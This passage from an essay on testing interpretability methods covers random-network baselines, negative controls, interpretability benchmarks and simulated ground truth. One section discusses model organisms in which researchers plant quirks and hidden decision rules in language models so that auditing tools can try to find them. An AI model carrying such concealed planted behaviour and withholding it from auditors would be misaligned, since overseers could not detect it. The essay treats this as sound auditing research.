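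Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on all the standard scores. The closest matches come from a third version, in which each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version reconstructed 0.79 of the activity, scored 0.88 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAE, and reached 0.78 on editing. But its directions are hardly random, because the constraint left the SAE plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The results show that good scores don't require directions to move far from where they started, which is weaker than showing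 that random features do as well as learned ones.

A positive control in the same study gives stronger evidence against SAEs. The researchers built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43% of the features.

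### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, published in December 2025, proposes treating every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first declare which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take (such as a circuit or a linear probe), and how they will measure its errors. They would then report how much error remains, how much the result varies with the data and random seed, and whether other explanations fit equally well. Finally, they would test the result against explicit alternatives, such as a random network.

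The test is simple. Researchers run the same method on B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, p stays below 0.05 if no more than four of them match the real network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this to *probes*, simple models trained to predict a property from a network's activity. Probes on every layer of BERT detected the sentiment of film reviews far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. A third probe estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and they still explained 38% after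 passing through random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contained.

On sentiment, BERT's failure to beat the random networks is only weak evidence that it learned nothing, and later layers showed a growing advantage. Even random embeddings give each word its own vector, so a probe can probably predict sentiment fairly well from words like "awful".

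The proposal takes little enough computation to be practical, since some alternatives need only one extra run of the network and the method does not require retraining it. It sensibly exempts exploratory work, but this leaves a loophole because researchers can call almost anything exploratory. The proposal also lets researchers choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, as long as they disclose the choice.

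A random network can't expose every mistake, either. In the small network where two nodes both copy the input, an explanation containing only one node reproduces the output as well as the correct explanation does, so both would get the same p-value. The proposal therefore includes a separate check for whether other explanations fit.

### A random network is not empty

Unlike a dead salmon shown photographs, a random network does process its input. Heap and colleagues raise this objection to their own test, noting that the SAEs may have correctly described a simple computation that random networks perform.

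The mathematics supports them. Suppose an input x is a mixture of a few active features z, combined by a matrix D, plus noise:

x = Dz + noise

A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

A purely linear layer keeps the same few features active and only changes their directions, so an SAE that finds them is correct. Real layers are not purely linear, but Heap and colleagues found that passing word vectors through a small random network with a nonlinear step made them, if anything, easier to describe with a few active features.

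Their comparisons fit this account. The scores stayed high when the weights were randomised, which left the structure of the text in place. They collapsed when noise at the input destroyed that structure, even though the learned weights were intact. The noise comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because a trained model can't do much with words it no longer recognises. Still, the two results together suggest that the scores depend heavily on the text.

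A feature found in a random network is a false alarm only if someone claims that training put it there. Similarly, the analysis of the Oulu scans found a real signal from a vein, and the error would have been to call it brain activity.

The objection also implies that random networks should be best at separating learned from inherited structure when the input doesn't already display the concept. Chess seems to be such a case. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way that words are.

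### Choosing the comparison

A good negative control removes the thing the claim is about and keeps as much as possible of everything else.

| Claim | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| A task activates this brain region | The same analysis on resting scans with a pretended task |
| Two groups of people differ | The same data with group labels shuffled |
| Training put this information in the network | The same architecture with all weights random |
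| The layers add information to the embeddings | Random layers with the learned embeddings kept |
| This block of layers adds it | Random weights in that block only |
| Individual neurons carry the concept | The same activity after a random rotation |
| An SAE's learned directions matter | An SAE with its directions fixed at random |
| This circuit is special | Random circuits of the same size |

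The rotation in the sixth row mixes the neurons together without losing any information. It is a good control for a claim about single neurons, but not for the claim that a layer contains the information, because a linear probe can do equally well before and after the rotation.

None of these comparisons shows what a component does with its information. To test this, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what the component is supposed to do, then predicting what an intervention on it should change, when and where, and what it should leave mostly unchanged. The last prediction works as a negative control inside the experiment. If removing a supposed negation detector also ruins the model's arithmetic, the fact that the model handles negation worse is poor evidence that the component detects negation.

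## Realism against certainty about the right answer

Researchers trying to make AI models more capable can work fast on weak evidence because public benchmarks soon expose bad ideas. In *Zach Furman's Shortform*, a 2025 thread on the forum LessWrong, Furman warned that interpretability lacks this check, since no benchmark measures whether somebody has understood a network. He cited the microprocessor study to show how easily standard methods produce plausible stories.

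A researcher who worked on InterpBench, the collection of small transformers with built-in algorithms, asked in reply why the field should not simply require tests on networks with known ground truth. Researchers would then only have to make the test networks realistic enough, rather than guard against every possible source of error, and a better-executed InterpBench could plausibly achieve that realism.

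Furman agreed that such research was valuable but described a dilemma. Researchers who train a network naturally can't be sure which algorithm it learned, but if they force an algorithm on it, they can't be sure that the training method or the algorithm itself resembles anything in a natural network. He didn't think the problem was unsolvable, but he concluded that nobody should try to raise scores on InterpBench the way developers do on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

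On his website, InterpBench's first author, Gupta, calls the work elegant but "completely useless", mainly because it doesn't scale. Getting the training to work took far too long even on small programs. Any combination of components outside the circuit might affect the output, so the number of interventions to check doubles with each added component and exceeds a million at 20. His verdict is too harsh, because the benchmark separated two discovery methods that earlier tests had rated about equal. But if the training doesn't scale, researchers can be certain of the algorithm only in networks far smaller than the ones they want to understand.

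### Planting a behaviour instead of an algorithm

A common compromise is to train an ordinary language model to show an unusual behaviour. Researchers then know which behaviour they trained but not how the network produces it, so they can test whether a method reveals the behaviour but not whether it recovers the mechanism.

*The Model Organism Lottery* tested how much the training matters. The researchers planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each one in seven ways and adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often, with nearly all within 6 percentage points of a reference version.

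Four methods for reading a model's internal activity gave very different results for different versions of the same planted quirk. The easiest version to read depended on the quirk, the method and the model. Mixing the quirk into the model's original training data, the most realistic of the seven approaches, often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards. Passing the quirk to a second model, by training that model on the first one's answers, generally made it much harder still. Tests on the usual kind of planted quirk may therefore overstate how well the methods work.

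In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found a bias in the other direction. They measured how much training had damaged a set of published models with planted decision rules, such as when to buy a car. On average, the models kept 86% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 47% of its score for how natural the reasoning looked. Some had learned to answer with a bare yes or no, and gave no reasons when an auditor asked for them. A realistic model might have answered, so the test understated what an auditor can learn by asking.

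Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models more gently and tried nine tools on both versions. One was the logit lens, which translates a layer's activity into the words the model would predict if that layer were the last. It improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Among 19 models with the cake, food and submarine quirks, it also worked better on those that had stayed closer to the original, with a correlation of 0.76 for general knowledge. The sample of models and quirks is small, and the models' training also differed in other ways.

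These findings are compatible because one study made the training process more realistic and the other measured how closely the finished model resembled the original. Together they mean that a researcher who has tested a method on a single planted quirk can't tell whether the method's score is too high or too low.

To make the models more realistic, Wang and colleagues average their weights with the original's:

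new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

The model has the planted behaviour at full strength and all the damage at q = 1, and neither at q = 0. Lowering q makes the model more natural but leaves researchers less sure that it still does what they trained it to do.

### When success should carry over

A method's success on a known system is more likely to carry over to a target if the known system breaks the method's assumptions in the same ways as the target and produces data with similar statistics. The method should also succeed on many different known systems without having been tuned on them.

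Optical microscopy shows why a simulation has to break the same assumptions that real data break. *Review of data processing of functional optical microscopy for neuroscience* (Benisty, Song et al., 2022) describes software that takes a video of glowing brain tissue and works out where each neuron is and when it was active. Such software often assumes that the noise in each pixel is independent and follows a bell curve. Real noise doesn't, and activity from one cell can leak into the record of another. One investigation found that 15% to 25% of the apparent bursts of activity were false, enough to distort findings about which neurons encode an animal's location. A simulation with bell-curve noise wouldn't reveal this error, and neither would one that broke an unrelated assumption, for example by letting the tissue drift.

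Researchers in signal processing worked on matching the statistics of real data well before the microprocessor study. Nykter, Aho and colleagues (2006), in *Simulation of microarray data with realistic characteristics*, simulated microarrays, glass slides with thousands of spots that measure how active different genes are. They started from known gene activity and blurred it, because a real sample averages over many cells. They then added noise, with settings that users can estimate from real measurements, and generated an image of the slide with misshapen spots, scratches and air bubbles. Analysis software had to process this image as it would a real scan.

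This made the measurement realistic, but the biology was harder to simulate realistically. Nykter and colleagues note that scientists don't know most gene networks well enough to simulate them, so their example used a randomly wired network. That may be good enough for testing software that only detects genes whose activity differs between two samples. It is a weaker test of a method meant to recover the wiring, because nobody could copy the wiring from nature. Methods for finding mechanisms in brains and language models have the same problem.

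Benisty and colleagues caution that simple simulations can miss complications in real data, such as irregular noise, while complex ones can take too much computing time and memory and reproduce details that don't affect the test. They cite the NAOMi simulator as an attempt to balance the two. Real recordings can make up for some of these limits. Electrodes can confirm when a few of the filmed cells fired, but too few to check a whole video. People can also mark cells by eye, but they miss some, so a cell found only by the software may be real or an error. Benisty and colleagues would like to see many real and synthetic datasets in one collection, as SpikeForest provides for spike sorting.

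Using varied systems also guards against the bias that any simulation has towards methods that share its assumptions. Nykter and colleagues recommend combining results from several kinds of simulation to avoid this bias. This works if the simulations err in different directions, but if they all assume, for example, that genes respond independently, combining their results doesn't remove the error.

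The number and variety of systems also matter. The 61 models in *The Model Organism Lottery* cover only three quirks and two architectures, so they are much less informative than 61 unrelated models would be.

Tuning is the easiest of the four to prevent, at least partly, because organisers can keep some test cases secret. This stops developers from fitting their methods to particular cases, but they can still fit them to the general type of system in the benchmark. Furman's warning about chasing scores applies to both kinds of tuning.

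The conditions about assumptions and statistics are partly circular. Researchers cannot tell whether a test network resembles a language model in the respects that matter unless they know which respects matter, and that depends on how the language model works. The regressions by Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers can make progress without this knowledge by building known systems that range from crude to realistic and checking whether a method's score changes with realism. If the score stays flat, they can reasonably expect a similar score on a slightly more realistic system. If it rises or falls steeply, as it did for the logit lens, the score on any single test system is a poor guide to how the method will perform on the target.

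### Testing on networks that nobody understands

Lindsay would test methods on trained networks, even though the right answer is not known for them. She accepts that tests on data with known ground truth are standard and important in developing methods, but she worries about steering and overly simple data in such tests. Trained networks avoid both problems because people know as little about the networks' algorithms as they do about the brain's. She prefers these networks to a microprocessor because they share basic features with brains, such as many simple units that work in parallel and add up weighted inputs.

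The networks used to test a method don't have to work the way brains do. A useful method should reveal something about two animals that solve a task differently, and Lindsay argues that the same goes for a network and a brain, provided that the network meets the method's assumptions. If critics suspect that a method depends on some unstated property of brains, such as learning from local signals, researchers can train networks that have the property and test the method on them.

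She requires the insight to correctly predict the result of a new experiment on the network, rather than match a known answer. A researcher studying a brain can blame a failed prediction on an unrecorded region or a change in the animal's mood. Neither excuse applies to a network, because every unit is recorded.

Such work had already raised doubts about some popular methods. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks where sharply tuned units mattered far less to performance than neuroscientists would have expected, and strong tuning was sometimes associated with worse performance.

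In her example of the digit classifier, demixed principal component analysis (demixed PCA) looks for patterns of activity that each vary with only the digit or only the noise. Applied to this case, her four grades look roughly like this:

| Grade | Result for the digit classifier |
|---|---|
| Null or uninterpretable | Every pattern still mixes digit and noise |
| Some intuition | The patterns separate somewhat, but suggest no particular experiment |
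| Clear enough to guide an experiment | Some patterns carry only noise, so removing them should help |
| Confirmed by the experiment | The network recognises digits better without them |

Lindsay imagines a large grid with methods as rows and networks as columns. A row would show where a method works, and a column would show which methods suit a kind of network. She suggests preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their plan before the work begins, to hold them to the methods and networks they chose.

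The order of the grades is questionable because an insight that is clear enough to test but turns out to be false gets the third grade, above a vague one that is correct. This does little harm on an artificial network, since the experiment reveals the mistake, but the experiment is often impossible on a brain, where a clear but false insight is worse than none. The sketch of the grid does at least label such cases "Not confirmed".

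### What a confirmed prediction can hide

A small invented network shows how much depends on the experiment. Let d be 1 for one digit and −1 for another, and let n be 1 or −1 for two types of noise. One layer has two units:

u₁ = d + n

u₂ = d − n

Demixed principal component analysis separates the digit d from the noise n perfectly, because the sum of the two units depends only on the digit and their difference depends only on the noise. Removing the noise pattern leaves both units equal to d, and doubling it gives d + 2n and d − 2n.

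Suppose three networks share this layer but use it differently. The first outputs the sign of the two units' sum. The second outputs the sign of u₁, or a random sign when u₁ is 0. The third outputs the sign of whichever unit is above 1.5 or below −1.5, or a random sign if neither is.

| How the network reads the layer | Accuracy, intact | Noise pattern removed | Noise pattern doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
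| Adds both units | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reads only u₁ | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Needs a unit beyond ±1.5 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The analysis gives the same result for all three networks because the layer's activity is the same in each. Only the second network improves when the noise pattern is removed, as Lindsay's example predicts. That network doesn't use the separation of digits from noise, and it improves because the experiment does the separating for it. A researcher might still take the improvement as proof that the network recognises digits by separating them from noise. The first network does use the separation, but its unchanged accuracy would count as a failed prediction.

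The third network gets worse because the experiment creates activity that the intact network never produces. Normally one unit is at 2 or −2 and the other at 0. After the removal, both are at 1 or both at −1, and neither passes the threshold. The replaced signals distorted circuit scores in transformers in much the same way.

These are problems with a single experiment more than with the whole proposal. Doubling the noise pattern exposes the second network, and the two experiments together give a different result for each of the three. But somebody has to think of the rival explanations first. It would also help to preregister the prediction along with the methods and networks, because otherwise a researcher could count either a rise in accuracy or no change as a success.

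Experiments on a real system can show that some of a method's findings are false, but they can't show how many mechanisms the method missed, because nobody knows which mechanisms exist. Estimating the share it misses requires a system whose mechanisms are already known.

### Scoring methods on ordinary language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also chose realism in *MIB*, a public benchmark. They used four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, and tasks such as completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. To discourage tuning to the benchmark, they keep one test set private and chose two tasks that had not been studied much.

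One half of the benchmark scores circuit discovery, with the full model's behaviour in place of ground truth. Let m be the gap between the scores that a network gives to the right answer and to a particular wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit is then

f = (m of the circuit − m with everything replaced) / (m of the full model − m with everything replaced)

If the three values of m are 4, 1 and 5, f is (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. A method must supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Its main score is the average distance between f and 1, so 0 is best.

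Mueller and colleagues also trained one network to complete names using a known circuit, as InterpBench does, and scored each method on how well it picked out the true connections. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table compares the results with those for two ordinary models on the same task.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
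|---|---|---|---|
| Measures each connection's effect exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, averages as replacement signals | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| EAP, signals from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The exact method had the best score on GPT-2 but did worse than random circuits on the model with the known circuit. Taken separately, these results would lead researchers to opposite conclusions about the method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it measures connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of changing many together.

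Neither column is clearly the one to trust. The known circuit comes from a single specially trained network. The behavioural score fills in missing signals from another prompt, so it favours methods that search with the same kind of signal. Mueller and colleagues expected this bias. Nykter and colleagues described the same bias in simulations, and using a real model doesn't remove it. The activations version of EAP-IG does well in all three columns, which is better evidence than a high score in any one of them, but it fell behind plain EAP when Llama-3.1 answered science questions.

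Other projects use different substitutes. *MechRL* (2026) compares its circuits with previously published ones and argues that a match shows a circuit captures the real mechanism. That claim is too strong, because the published name-completion circuit in GPT-2 left out a component with a large effect. The project sensibly also checks that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour and that random circuits of the same size don't reproduce it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, gives separate scores for overlap with other circuits, recovery of behaviour and usefulness in applications, because these can disagree.

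The other half of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular quantity, using a hypothesis in place of ground truth. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens. This would happen in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, copying the activity there from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

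No method did well on the carry variable. Even in the best layer, scores were about chance for Gemma-2 (36% to 46%) and ranged from 46% to 66% for Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form the methods can't detect. A low score could therefore reflect a bad method or a false hypothesis.

A method's failure is more informative when another method succeeds on the same problem. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis was that the model works out the position of the right answer before it retrieves the letter. Distributed alignment search reached 96% on Gemma-2 in its best layer, so something in the model behaves very much like a stored position. Features from a sparse autoencoder reached only 57%, and individual neurons 76%. This is fair evidence against using the autoencoder to find such variables. The comparison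 with distributed alignment search is less fair, because that method uses the hypothesis to learn which patterns to look for, while the autoencoder's features exist before anyone states a hypothesis. Fitting to the hypothesis also makes the success of distributed alignment search weaker evidence that the hypothesis is right.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists as an open question whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth. For addition, researchers could at least narrow the possibilities by training a network to add with a carry variable and running on it the same methods that failed to find one in Gemma-2. If the methods found the carry there, their failure on Gemma-2 would be some evidence that Gemma-2 adds in another way, provided that Gemma-2 would store a carry in a similar form.
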